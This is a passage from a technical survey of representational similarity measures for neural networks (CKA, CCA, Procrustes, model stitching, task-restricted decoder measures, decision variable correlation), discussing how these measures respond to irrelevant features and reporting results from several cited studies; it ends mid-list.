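No measure was consistently the best. Procrustes stayed in the top half in every domain, while the CCA variants mostly ranked low. Distance correlation was near the top in all three domains, but median ranks hide large differences between individual tests. For example, Jaccard similarity was on average the best measure for tracking one kind of output difference, but according to the survey, its rank on that test ranged from 1 to 18 depending on the model and dataset. In ordering layers by depth, PWCCA had a correlation of 1.00 on BERT but only 0.11 on ResNet-18. Preprocessing also affected the rankings. Procrustes without the scaling to equal norm ranked 4th, 11th and 5th in the three domains.

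Most of the benchmark provides little evidence about how measures respond to added features. Except in its depth test, it compares final hidden layers within a single architecture, so both layers have the same width and the score expected by chance hardly varies between pairs. These comparisons would not penalize a measure whose score rises with width.

The shortcut test by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues comes closest to testing how similarity measures respond to irrelevant added features. They trained networks on data containing an artificial cue that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance, and recorded activations on test data where the cue was random. A network that had relied on the cue would still represent it, and a good measure should distinguish that network from one that had learned to ignore it. On ResNet-18, CKA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly,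 with a score of 1.00, and PWCCA reached 0.99, but SVCCA scored only 0.55. On BERT, all four did poorly, scoring between 0.32 and 0.43.

However, a measure scores better on this test if it responds to an extra feature, because the networks that contain the feature also use it. In the appended-feature test, no network uses the added features, so a measure scores better if it ignores them. Activations alone don't show which features a network uses, so a measure computed from them can't be relied on to pass both tests.

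In photographs of faces, hair and eyes appear together, so two networks can seem similar although one uses the hair and the other the eyes. The survey describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues generated images that produced the same representations in one network but no longer contained both features together. On these images, CKA between the two networks dropped drastically. Where such images are available, they test more directly than noise columns whether two networks use the same features.

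### Newer measures and outside references

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to improve on these results by comparing several layers at once. They convert each layer's similarity table into the step probabilities of a random walk among the inputs, then multiply the resulting tables. In theory, a resemblance between inputs that appears in only one layer fades from the product, so independent noise in each layer should fade too. But a useless feature that passes through every layer would remain. They did not test appended features, and they acknowledge that successive layers are far from independent.

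Their version of CKA reached a correlation of 0.41 on the antonym task, where none of Ding and colleagues' measures had exceeded 0.24. (They label this as a Kendall correlation, but their figures for the older measures match Ding and colleagues' Spearman values.) It also raised the correlation with accuracy differences between BERT models from −0.06 for ordinary CKA to 0.43, but on ResNet-18 it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.17. The best choice of layers differed between tests, so it is hard to choose layers without a known right answer to check against.

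A measure that is good at ignoring useless features can be bad at telling different models apart. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether measures could separate 35 image models into families by architecture and type of training. They used d-prime, which is the gap between the average scores within and between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, Procrustes 3.03, and linear predictivity scored lowest at 2.02. The flexibility that lets a regression discard useless features also lets it match models whose architectures really differ. The test assumes that families ought to differ, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not address added features.

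The choice of inputs can matter more than any of this. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic positions of vowels, a reference independent of neural networks. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked them almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy cases such as untrained networks. Among the 16 trained models and standard sound features, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

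Khaous and Wisniewski then varied which vowels they compared. Pretrained models had scored 0.0545 higher than standard sound features, but that gap differed by 0.146 on average between two random choices of five English vowels. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A measure's response to added features can also change with the inputs, because a layer's participation ratio depends on them, so an appended-feature test on one set of photographs does not show how the measure will behave on another. The test should use the same kinds of inputs, grouped the same way, as the comparison it is meant to support.

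## Model stitching: letting later layers discard what they do not use

Every measure so far compares two tables of activations. Model stitching instead joins the two networks and tests whether the combination still works. A small connecting layer links the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of the other, the receiver. If the combination is as accurate as the intact receiver, the sender's layers provide everything the receiver's later layers need. Useless features in the sender do not lower accuracy, because the connecting layer can drop them.

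### The procedure

Bansal and colleagues use the following version:

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks.
2. Run the inputs through the sender up to a chosen layer.
3. Pass the activations through the connecting layer and then through the receiver's remaining layers.
4. Train the connecting layer, and nothing else, to minimize the error on the task's training set.
5. Measure the error on test data and subtract the error of the intact receiver.

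Let $r$ be the sender's representation, $A$ the receiver, $A_{>\ell}$ its layers after layer $\ell$, $\mathcal S$ the set of permitted connecting layers and $\mathcal L$ the error. The result is the stitching penalty:

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal L(A).$$

A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own. (Bansal and colleagues write "non-negative" at this point, evidently meaning "non-positive".)

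The choice of $\mathcal S$ determines which differences stitching ignores. In convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues use a 1-by-1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position in the image. It can recombine channels but cannot put shuffled pixels back in order. In transformers, they apply the same linear map to every token.

A more powerful connecting layer could learn the task by itself, but Bansal and colleagues found that enlarging the convolution from 1-by-1 to 9-by-9 hardly changed the test error. Retraining all of the later layers, however, gave a result that could not distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

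### Stitching a padded layer

Suppose the sender's layer is the padded representation $[X\;Z]$ from the running example, with 512 original features and 1,000 noise columns, and the receiver's later layers expect $X$. The connecting layer can then use the matrix

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}I_{512}\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad [X\;Z]\,S=X.$$

The zeros remove the noise, so the receiver gets exactly the activations it would have computed itself. The penalty is zero at every noise strength, whereas CKA for the same pair ranged from 0.11 to 0.96.

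In the other direction, the sender has only $X$ and the receiver takes $[X\;Z]$ as input. No linear map can produce $Z$ from $X$, so the connecting layer usually does best by supplying $X$ and filling the remaining columns with zeros. If the receiver's next layer computes $XV+ZW$ and $W$ is zero, the receiver's output stays the same and the penalty is again zero.

If $W$ is not zero, removing the noise can improve accuracy. Suppose the receiver decides between two classes by the sign of one number, to which $X$ contributes $+2$ or $-2$ with a standard deviation of 1. If each noise column has variance 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.05, the noise adds a variance of 2.5. The intact receiver is then right about 86 percent of the time, and the stitched network about 98 percent. If the extra columns instead held a real property that the receiver needs and $X$ lacks, the penalty would be positive.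 This is why *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* counts two representations as functionally similar only if there is a good connecting layer in each direction.

All of this assumes enough data to find the right connecting layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed formula for the linear map that best reproduces the receiver's activations. The map is $P^{+}B$, where $P$ holds the sender's activations, $B$ holds the receiver's, and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$. With at least 1,512 independent inputs, the formula gives exactly the matrix $S$ above. With fewer, many maps fit the training inputs perfectly, and the formula gives the one with the smallest weights, which puts some weight on the noise.

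If all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a map fitted this way with $n$ training inputs misses, on average, a share $1-n/1512$ of each original feature's variance on new inputs. That is 34 percent with 1,000 training inputs and 67 percent with 500, even though the map fits the training inputs perfectly in both cases. Without the noise columns, 512 inputs would have been enough to avoid this error. Stitching two different networks takes many more inputs, because the receiver's features are not exact combinations of the sender's. Convolutional layers need fewer images, because every position in an image provides a row of data.

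### What Bansal and colleagues found

Bansal and colleagues tested stitching mostly on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Networks compared | Stitching result | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, different random seeds | Up to 3 percent more error | Varied, sometimes 0 |
| Self-supervised and supervised training | Up to 5 percent more error | 0.35 to 0.9 in the CIFAR-10 test, where the penalty was at most 3 percent |
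| More and fewer training images | Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000 | As low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 |
| Wider and narrower networks | Wider early layers improved a narrower receiver, but not the reverse | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Untrained sender, trained receiver | Small penalty at early layers, large at later ones | The same trend |

The comparison across seeds covered ResNet-18 at three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. Self-supervised networks learn features without labels and use labels only to train a final linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, stitching such a network to a supervised one reduced accuracy no more than stitching two supervised networks with different seeds, although CKA was lower for the first pair.

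Bansal and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised and supervised networks differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. But the low CKA scores could also come from differences in the scale of useful features or in the number of copies of them. A linear connecting layer can correct for these differences because it can undo any invertible linear map, and it can also discard useless features. Ten mismatched copies, as in the example by Yamins and Nayebi, lower CKA to 0.20 but would not add to the stitching penalty. Low CKA with a low penalty therefore shows that the receiver can use the sender's features, but not that useless features caused the low CKA.

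*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based. Strong alignment can therefore guarantee that stitching works well, but weak alignment does not imply that it works badly, because the error may be far below the bound.

The untrained sender in the last row tests whether the connecting layer is learning the task instead of translating between networks. The penalty is large at later layers, which suggests that the connecting layer is not simply learning the task there. At early layers the penalty is small, so successful stitching there is weak evidence about what either network learned. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* likewise suggests using a randomly initialized network to measure how much unwanted learning the connecting layer does.

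Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the task. A layer that represents only animals would have no penalty in a receiver that detects animals but a large one in a receiver that detects brightness. But they argue that networks learn similar features for many natural tasks. In one test, they trained a network only to tell animals from objects, and its first half worked as well in a ten-class receiver as the receiver's own layers. Networks trained with 10 or 50 percent random labels gave the same result, but a network trained entirely on random labels did not.

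Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions about networks trained from different seeds. On ResNet-20, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals at most layers, and the worst case, just after the first convolution, retained 80 percent of the original accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues also limited the number of directions the connecting layer could pass, and found that the variance along a direction did not correspond directly to how much useful information it carried, which supports the earlier doubts about SVCCA and PWCCA.

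### Stitching layers that should not match

Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every layer to every other layer across 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, giving 256 ordered pairs of networks. A late sender layer worked well in almost any earlier position in the receiver, even a distant one, although they had expected each sender layer to work with one or two nearby receiver layers. Stitching an early sender layer into a late position usually failed.

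Hernandez and colleagues offer two main explanations. Either late layers still contain whatever earlier layers need, which might be only the class of the image, or the connecting layer produces activations that the receiver would never compute but still classifies correctly. To test the second explanation, they compared the connecting layer's output with the activations that the receiver normally computes. The output was further from those activations than when they trained the layer to match them, but not by the large margin they had predicted, so they could not decide between the explanations.

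### Networks that rely on different cues

If the later layers need only the class, stitching may also join networks that recognize it in different ways. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. They trained one ResNet-18 to classify the digit while the color varied at random, so it had to use shape. They trained another to classify the color while the digit varied, and a third on plain colored patches with no digit.

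They then stitched each network into the shape network and trained the connecting layer on images in which every digit had its own color. The intact shape network was 97.8 percent accurate on these images. Accuracy rose to 99.9 percent when the early layers came from either color network and were joined before the first block. By the usual standard, networks that use only color were fully compatible with a network that uses only shape.

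A color network might still have passed on shape information, so Smith and colleagues removed that information. They took a receiver trained on grayscale digits and trained the connecting layer on plain patches of color, with each color standing for one class. Accuracy was 100 percent at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0 percent for the intact receiver on digits. Stitching also worked when they replaced the sender's activations with random clusters, one per class.

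The next table shows their results with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. The stylized network learned from images without their usual textures, which pushes it to rely on shape. The baseline is the intact receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the stylized network, whose baseline is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. All values are percentages.

| Sender | Receiver | Joined before block 3 | Joined before the final layer | Baseline |
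|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Stylized network | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized network | ImageNet network | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong network | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters | ImageNet network | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |

Linear algebra explains most of this. Suppose the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, with linearly independent centers $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$. For any ten target activations $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, some matrix $S$ satisfies $\mu_cS=t_c$ for every class $c$. The connecting layer can therefore map each cluster to activations that the receiver classifies correctly, whatever the clusters were based on. Smith and colleagues favor the same explanation. When they widened the random clusters, the accuracy of a digit receiver fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent.

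Some of these experiments are stronger evidence against ordinary stitching than others. The tests with patches, birdsong and random clusters train the connecting layer on a different task from the receiver's, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge departs from the original procedure. The first test with colored digits follows that procedure more closely, but it is so easy that even untrained senders beat the intact shape network, so the control that Bansal and colleagues used would have exposed the problem. The test also uses only images in which color and shape indicate the same digit. If colors were assigned at random, a sender that represented only color would give the shape network no information about the digit.

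In practice, though, researchers often don't know which cues coincide in their data, and networks tend to learn such shortcuts. Smith and colleagues therefore advise against treating successful stitching as evidence that two networks capture the same information. They recommend building more test problems in which researchers know which cue each network uses.

### When the connecting layer improves the receiver

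A negative penalty is also hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues read it as a sign that the sender has better features, but Smith and colleagues found pairs in which each network appeared better than the other. The patch network was 68.6 percent accurate on the images with matched colors, and early layers from the shape network raised this to 98.5 percent. Early layers from the patch network also improved the shape network. However, stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 percent, so the connecting layer alone accounted for most of the shape network's gain.

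Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use self-stitching as a control in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*. They joined DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, one trained on images with text, and tested the result on classifying satellite images. A linear classifier on SigLIP2's final features was 53.5 percent accurate. With DINOv2 supplying the first 22 of 24 layers, accuracy was 71.8 percent, an apparent gain of 18 points. SigLIP2 stitched to itself at the same layer reached 68.9 percent, so only about 3 of those points came from combining the models.

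The connecting layer here was a small nonlinear network, which has more capacity to learn the task than a linear layer. But the example from Smith and colleagues shows that a linear layer can have the same effect, so a stitching study should report results for both the self-stitched receiver and the intact one.

Mai and colleagues also show that a stitch may fail because of how the connecting layer was trained. When they joined the same two models at layer 2 and trained the connecting layer directly on the task, accuracy was only 25.1 percent. Accuracy rose to 51.7 percent when they first trained the layer to reproduce the receiver's final features and then trained it on the task. Klabunde and colleagues warn that random variation in training makes stitching scores unstable. Smith and colleagues report an extreme case in which different starting weights for one connecting layer led to accuracies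 between 40 and 80 percent.

### Matching activations instead of answers

One way to keep the connecting layer from learning its own solution to the task is to train it without labels. Direct matching trains the layer to reproduce the receiver's usual activations as closely as possible, and measures the stitched network's accuracy only afterward. The procedure described so far, which trains the layer on the labels, is called task-loss matching.

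In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT), all trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer of the same network was the layer itself, and whether the most similar layer of another network was the corresponding one. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. "Direct matching, error" ranks layers by how closely their activations match, ignoring accuracy.

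| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT | Different seeds, ResNet-18 | Different seeds, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, error | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

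Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. This may be partly because many stitched networks were almost as accurate as the original, so their scores were nearly tied and small random differences decided which layer ranked first.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to tell its usual activations from unusual ones. The detector could often separate the connecting layer's output from the usual activations almost perfectly where task-loss matching gave excellent accuracy, but not where direct matching indicated high similarity. This supports the second explanation of Hernandez and colleagues, that the connecting layer produces unfamiliar activations that happen to lead to the right answer.

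However, the connecting layer can produce unfamiliar activations without cheating. If the sender has only $X$ and the receiver normally takes $[X\;Z]$, the layer puts zeros in place of the thousand noisy columns of $Z$. A detector could easily distinguish these activations from the receiver's usual ones, even though they contain everything the receiver uses.

Direct matching handles useless features well when scored by accuracy. An unrestricted linear regression fits each receiver column separately, so with enough data, adding a thousand noise columns to the receiver doesn't affect the fit to the other columns. When scored by error, direct matching has the same weakness as linear predictivity, because the receiver's noise counts as unmatched variance even if the receiver doesn't use it.

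Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching scored by accuracy. In a version of Ding and colleagues' sensitivity test, which deletes principal components, the rank correlation with probe accuracy across six combinations of model and dataset was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. In the specificity test, the ranges were 0.89 to 0.98 for direct matching and 0.86 to 0.99 for CKA.

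Direct matching can also underestimate similarity. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it ruined accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching succeeded. Mai and colleagues found the reason when they joined models at early layers: the match at the connecting layer was close, but the receiver's later layers amplified the small remaining errors. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that when task-loss matching fails, it can still show that two layers are not similar, because it fails despite being able to use unfamiliar solutions. The jump from 25.1 to 51.7 percent means that this inference is safe only after serious attempts to train the connecting layer well.

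### Adding a backward test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching could still join networks that rely on different cues. They trace the problem to invariances, which are changes to an input that a network ignores. A network that uses only color gives the same response to a red 3 and a red 7, while a network that uses shape does not. Ordinary stitching does not include the inputs that would reveal this difference.

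Their method creates such inputs:

1. For each training image, start from random pixels and adjust them for 200 steps, until the sender's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for the original image.
2. Run the new image through the intact receiver and record its response.
3. Train the connecting layer so that the stitched network gives the same response to the new image.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and compare its class probabilities with those of the intact receiver.

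If the receiver depends on something that the sender does not use, its response to the new image will have little to do with the original. The connecting layer then learns a mapping that fails on ordinary images. The target in step 3 has to come from the receiver. With the original labels as targets, both the sender's activations and the targets are nearly the same as before, so the test becomes ordinary stitching, as Athanasiadis and colleagues found when they tried it.

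In their main experiment, they stitched four senders into one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The first sender was the receiver itself, the second was trained from a different seed, and the third was trained with self-supervision. The fourth was trained on images with an added colored pixel that revealed the class, and without that pixel its accuracy was barely above chance. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four, whether the target was the label, the receiver's output or its activations. With the new inputs, similarity for the fourth sender quickly dropped to chance level, and similarity for the other three declined in the expected order.

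They also tested whether the connecting layer would pick up a cue that neither network had learned, using colored pixels in the images for stitching. The sender had been trained on a different classification task. Ordinary stitching exploited the pixels with every kind of target. The new inputs greatly reduced this effect and often nearly eliminated it.

Athanasiadis and colleagues recommend requiring compatibility in both senses, but found no single best target for step 3. Matching the receiver's output gave the highest similarity in transformers but left more room to exploit new cues. In one larger transformer, this target failed even when they stitched the network to itself. They also note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the results against, and that they studied only image classifiers.

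The new images start as random pixels, and two networks may respond differently to them while agreeing on every photograph. A low score therefore shows that the receiver depends on something the sender ignores, but that difference may never matter on ordinary inputs. This may explain some of the decline for networks with different seeds. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the highest similarity between networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs. Earlier studies had found that the invariances of such networks are less idiosyncratic. The method also takes a lot of computation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the nine positions Athanasiadis and colleagues tested in ResNet-18, it requires 90 million image updates per sender.

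### Features a network contains and features it uses

The earlier linear networks for the cats and trucks, which output either animal or brightness, show where stitching still goes wrong. In the table, each stitched network has to perform the receiver's task. "Works" means that stitching adds no penalty, and "fails" means that the stitched network does no better than guessing.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Pictures | CKA | 1 into 2 | 2 into 1 |
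|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains both, reports animal | Contains and reports animal | All four | 0.71 | Works | Works |
| Contains both, reports brightness | Contains and reports animal | All four | 0.71 | Works | Fails |
| Contains and reports brightness | Contains and reports animal | All four | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Contains both, reports brightness | Contains both, reports animal | All four | 1 | Works | Works |
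| Contains and reports brightness | Contains and reports animal | White cat and black truck only | 1 | Works | Works |

In the first row, where the networks compute the same thing, stitching resolves the objection raised by Bansal and colleagues, because the extra brightness feature does not reduce performance in either direction. Stitching in both directions is necessary because in the second row the networks compute different things, but CKA and stitching from network 1 into network 2 give the same results as in the first row.

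The last row reproduces the problem that Smith and colleagues found. When every animal is white and every truck is black, the two features are identical, and CKA gives the same wrong result as stitching. The backward test can correct this by generating an image as bright as the white cat but with no cat in it. Including the black cat and the white truck would correct it with much less work.

Neither remedy helps in the fourth row, where the networks use different features but each contains both. Each network can therefore supply the feature the other uses, and any image that matches on both features gets the same response from the receiver. The fourth row differs from the third only in that each network has gained a feature it does not use. Stitching thus meets the requirement that unused features never lower the similarity of networks that use the same features, but not the requirement that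 they never raise the similarity of networks that use different ones.

Stitching can do worse than CKA on this second requirement. If each network's unused feature is a tenth as strong as the feature it uses, CKA between the two networks is 0.02. But a linear connecting layer multiplies the weak feature by ten, and the stitched network works perfectly. Stitching is therefore a good test of whether one network could work with another's features, but it cannot show that both networks rely on them. Showing that requires removing the feature from each network and measuring how much that network's accuracy falls.

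## Measures restricted to information a task needs

Model stitching deals with irrelevant features by letting a network's later layers ignore them. Other measures compare only the parts of two representations that help with a chosen task. Canonical CKA also discards unneeded features, but it identifies them from a network's outgoing weights, while most task-specific measures need only activations and labels. These task-specific measures build on the finding that CKA and CCA already measure agreement on random tasks.

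### Similarity scores as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from linear decoders. A linear decoder is a weighted sum of a layer's features, fitted to predict a target such as whether a picture shows an animal. Their argument has five steps:

1. Choose a target $t$, with one number for each of the $n$ inputs.
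2. For layer $X$, find the weights $w$ that maximize $\frac{1}{n}t^\top Xw-\frac{1}{2}w^\top Gw$. The first term rewards a readout $Xw$ that matches the target, and the matrix $G$ determines which weights are costly.
3. The best weights are $w^*=\frac{1}{n}G^{-1}X^\top t$. The readout is therefore $K_Xt$, where $K_X=\frac{1}{n}XG^{-1}X^\top$.
4. Do the same for layer $Y$ and take the dot product of the two readouts, $t^\top K_XK_Yt$.
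5. Average over random targets whose values are independent from one input to the next, with mean zero and variance 1. The terms that pair different inputs cancel, which leaves $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$.

Dividing this quantity by the square roots of its values for each layer compared with itself gives a score between 0 and 1. If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which penalizes only large weights, the score equals linear CKA. If $G$ is the layer's covariance matrix, which penalizes very active readouts, the score equals mean squared CCA for layers of equal width. The centered kernel distance of Xiong and colleagues can also be interpreted as an average distance between readouts.

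A random target assigns each picture a number unrelated to its content. A column of noise helps fit such targets as well as a column that detects animals does, so no feature is useless for fitting them. CKA and CCA average over such targets, so they count features even when those features are useless for a particular task.

Harvey and colleagues also show that if two suitably normalized layers are close in Procrustes distance, their readouts must be close on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between their similarity tables has a low participation ratio. In the running example with 20 strong directions, appending a thousand noise columns gives a difference with a participation ratio of about 78. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which CKA was still 0.96 but the Procrustes score fell to 0.58.

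### An example with two task features

The same derivation works with targets that someone has chosen. Harvey and colleagues give the formula for any distribution of targets and suggest fixed ones as a direction for later work. With targets $t_1,t_2,\dots$, a normalized version is

$$\frac{\sum_k\langle K_Xt_k,\,K_Yt_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_k\lVert K_Xt_k\rVert^2\;\sum_k\lVert K_Yt_k\rVert^2}}.$$

Suppose the task is to report whether a picture shows an animal and whether it was taken indoors. The two corresponding features each have variance 1. Each layer may also have four nuisance features, such as brightness, each with variance 4. All features are uncorrelated, and there are many inputs.

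If two layers share both task features but each has its own nuisance features, the numerator of CKA is $1+1=2$. Comparing each layer with itself gives $2+4\cdot4^2=66$, so CKA is $2/66\approx0.03$. The nuisance features do not covary with either target, so they get zero weight in the readouts. Both layers therefore produce the same two readouts, so the task-restricted score is 1.

| Task features in layer 1 | Task features in layer 2 | Nuisance features | CKA | Task score, weight penalty | Task score, regression |
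|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | Separate in each | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Both | In layer 2 only | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | Indoors | Shared | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Animal | Shared | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | Both, indoors at a tenth of its strength | Separate in each | 0.02 | 0.71 | 1 |

The "weight penalty" column uses the decoder that corresponds to CKA, and the "regression" column uses the one for CCA. The columns differ only in the last row, because regression can amplify a weak feature without a penalty. Choosing the task determines which features count, but researchers still have to decide whether the strength of those features should count too.

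With few inputs, unrelated representations can again look similar by chance, so researchers should fit the decoders on some inputs and compare the decoders' outputs on others, as with linear predictivity.

A high score is also uninformative when both layers predict the labels almost perfectly, because readouts that both match the labels must match each other. This is true even if one network recognizes animals by their fur and the other by the grass behind them.

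### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, avoid this problem by comparing readouts among images of the same class. Two networks may classify every cat correctly, but they may differ on which cats look most like dogs. Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures whether they agree on this, in five steps:

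1. Split each network's units, or each animal's recorded neurons, at random into two halves, and reduce each half to its first 25 principal components.
2. For each pair of classes, use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates them.
3. Project each image onto that direction. The resulting number is the image's decision variable, and a value near the midpoint between the classes means that the choice is uncertain.
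4. Correlate the decision variables of the two systems separately within each class.
5. Correct for noise, then average over all classes and pairs.

The correction uses the two halves of system $A$ and the two halves of system $B$. If $r(A_1,B_1)$ is the correlation between the decision variables from the first halves, and so on, the corrected value is

$$\frac{\left[r(A_1,B_1)\,r(A_1,B_2)\,r(A_2,B_1)\,r(A_2,B_2)\right]^{1/4}}{\left[r(A_1,A_2)\,r(B_1,B_2)\right]^{1/2}}.$$

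For example, if all four correlations between the systems are 0.3 and the halves of each system correlate at 0.6, DVC is 0.5. The formula assumes that both halves carry the same signal plus independent noise. DVC can exceed 1 when the noise is strong. Qian and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so unrelated systems get a small positive score.

One simulation kept the correlation between two systems' decision variables fixed while adding task-irrelevant fluctuations that both systems shared. As these grew stronger, RSA rose quickly and leveled off, because the irrelevant correlation came to outweigh the relevant one. DVC hardly changed. Shared irrelevant features also raise CKA. Suppose that, within one class, two layers each have a decision feature with variance 1, and these features correlate at 0.5, so CKA is 0.25. Adding a shared irrelevant feature with variance 4 raises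 CKA to 0.96, while the decision variables still correlate at 0.5.

The first step can undo this advantage. If a layer has 25 uncorrelated irrelevant features that all vary more than the direction separating the classes, they fill all 25 components and the reduction discards the relevant direction. This probably did not happen in the main experiments, because the classes remained easy to separate after the reduction, and using 10 or 50 components gave the same trend.

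Those experiments compared 43 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images in eight classes while electrodes recorded from the visual areas V4 and IT. DVC was about 0.57 between the monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between a classifier and a monkey. More accurate classifiers tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between DVC and accuracy on ImageNet. Training on larger datasets did not make classifiers more similar to the monkeys. Neither did training them to resist small adversarial changes to images, although this made those networks much more similar to one another.

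The decline with accuracy doesn't depend on DVC, since Qian and colleagues also found it using RSA on class averages. It also appeared in recordings from another monkey. The absolute values are harder to interpret. Raw pixels alone had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other, so part of the 0.29 may come from the images themselves, and the figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals. The reason for the decline may simply be that more accurate classifiers cluster each class more tightly, which would leave less meaningful variation within the class to correlate with anything.

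A decoder would be unnecessary if we compared only the systems' answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, can show how often two systems are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies predict. But Qian and colleagues prove that if the accuracies differ by $d$, kappa cannot exceed $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$. Two systems with accuracies of 90 and 60 percent cannot score above 0.45, even if the less accurate one fails only on the images that are hardest for the other.

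### Usable information

DVC assumes a linear decoder and a choice between two classes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* gives a more general definition. Two representations $R_1$ and $R_2$ are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither adds any information about the answer once the other is known:

$$I(R_2;Y\mid R_1)=I(R_1;Y\mid R_2)=0.$$

Here $I(R_2;Y\mid R_1)$ is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing $R_2$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $R_1$ is already known. Representational similarity is the special case in which $Y$ is the input, so the task is to reconstruct the whole picture. Any other task with a definite answer for each picture needs less information. Two representations that are similar for reconstruction are therefore similar for all such tasks, but two that are similar for one task may differ on others.

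Two networks are not functionally similar if only one of them keeps a feature that helps with $Y$, because that network has information that the other lacks. If the feature does not help with $Y$, the networks remain functionally similar but are no longer representationally similar. Two networks can also keep different irrelevant features and still be functionally similar.

As stated, the definition is too broad because it allows any method of extracting the information. Nearly every wide layer, trained or not, gives different activations to different pictures, so an unrestricted decoder could identify the picture from any of these layers. The same paper therefore restricts the decoder to a chosen family, such as linear maps. Usable information is the largest reduction in prediction error that a decoder in this family can achieve.

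For reconstruction with linear maps, the practical score is the linear predictivity between two representations in whichever direction is lower. Using the lower value prevents a representation that contains another from counting as equivalent to it. In the running example, the original layer and its padded copy have a practical score of 0.34 and a functional score of 1 for a task that needs only $X$.

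Under the unrestricted definition, noise that is fixed for each picture counts as information about the picture, because someone who knew the noise values could use them to identify it. Noise that changes at every presentation contains no such information, so adding it leaves two representations similar, although it still lowers the linear score.

The experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. Pairs with a reconstruction score close to 1 almost always had high functional similarity, but many pairs with low scores were also functionally similar. In another test, networks trained to recognize 100 classes were at least as similar for sorting images into 20 broader groups as for the original task, with rare exceptions among pairs that were already very similar. All the networks were trained with labels, and none were transformers.

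### Swapping activity between networks

Like stitching, decoding shows what information a layer contains but not whether the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the layer's activity and checking whether the network's behavior changes.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this by exchanging parts of the activity between networks. Model Alignment Search (MAS) works as follows:

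1. Give each network a rotation, with a scaling factor, that rearranges its activity into two blocks. The first is meant to hold everything that affects behavior and the second everything else.
2. Run a source network on one input and a target network on another.
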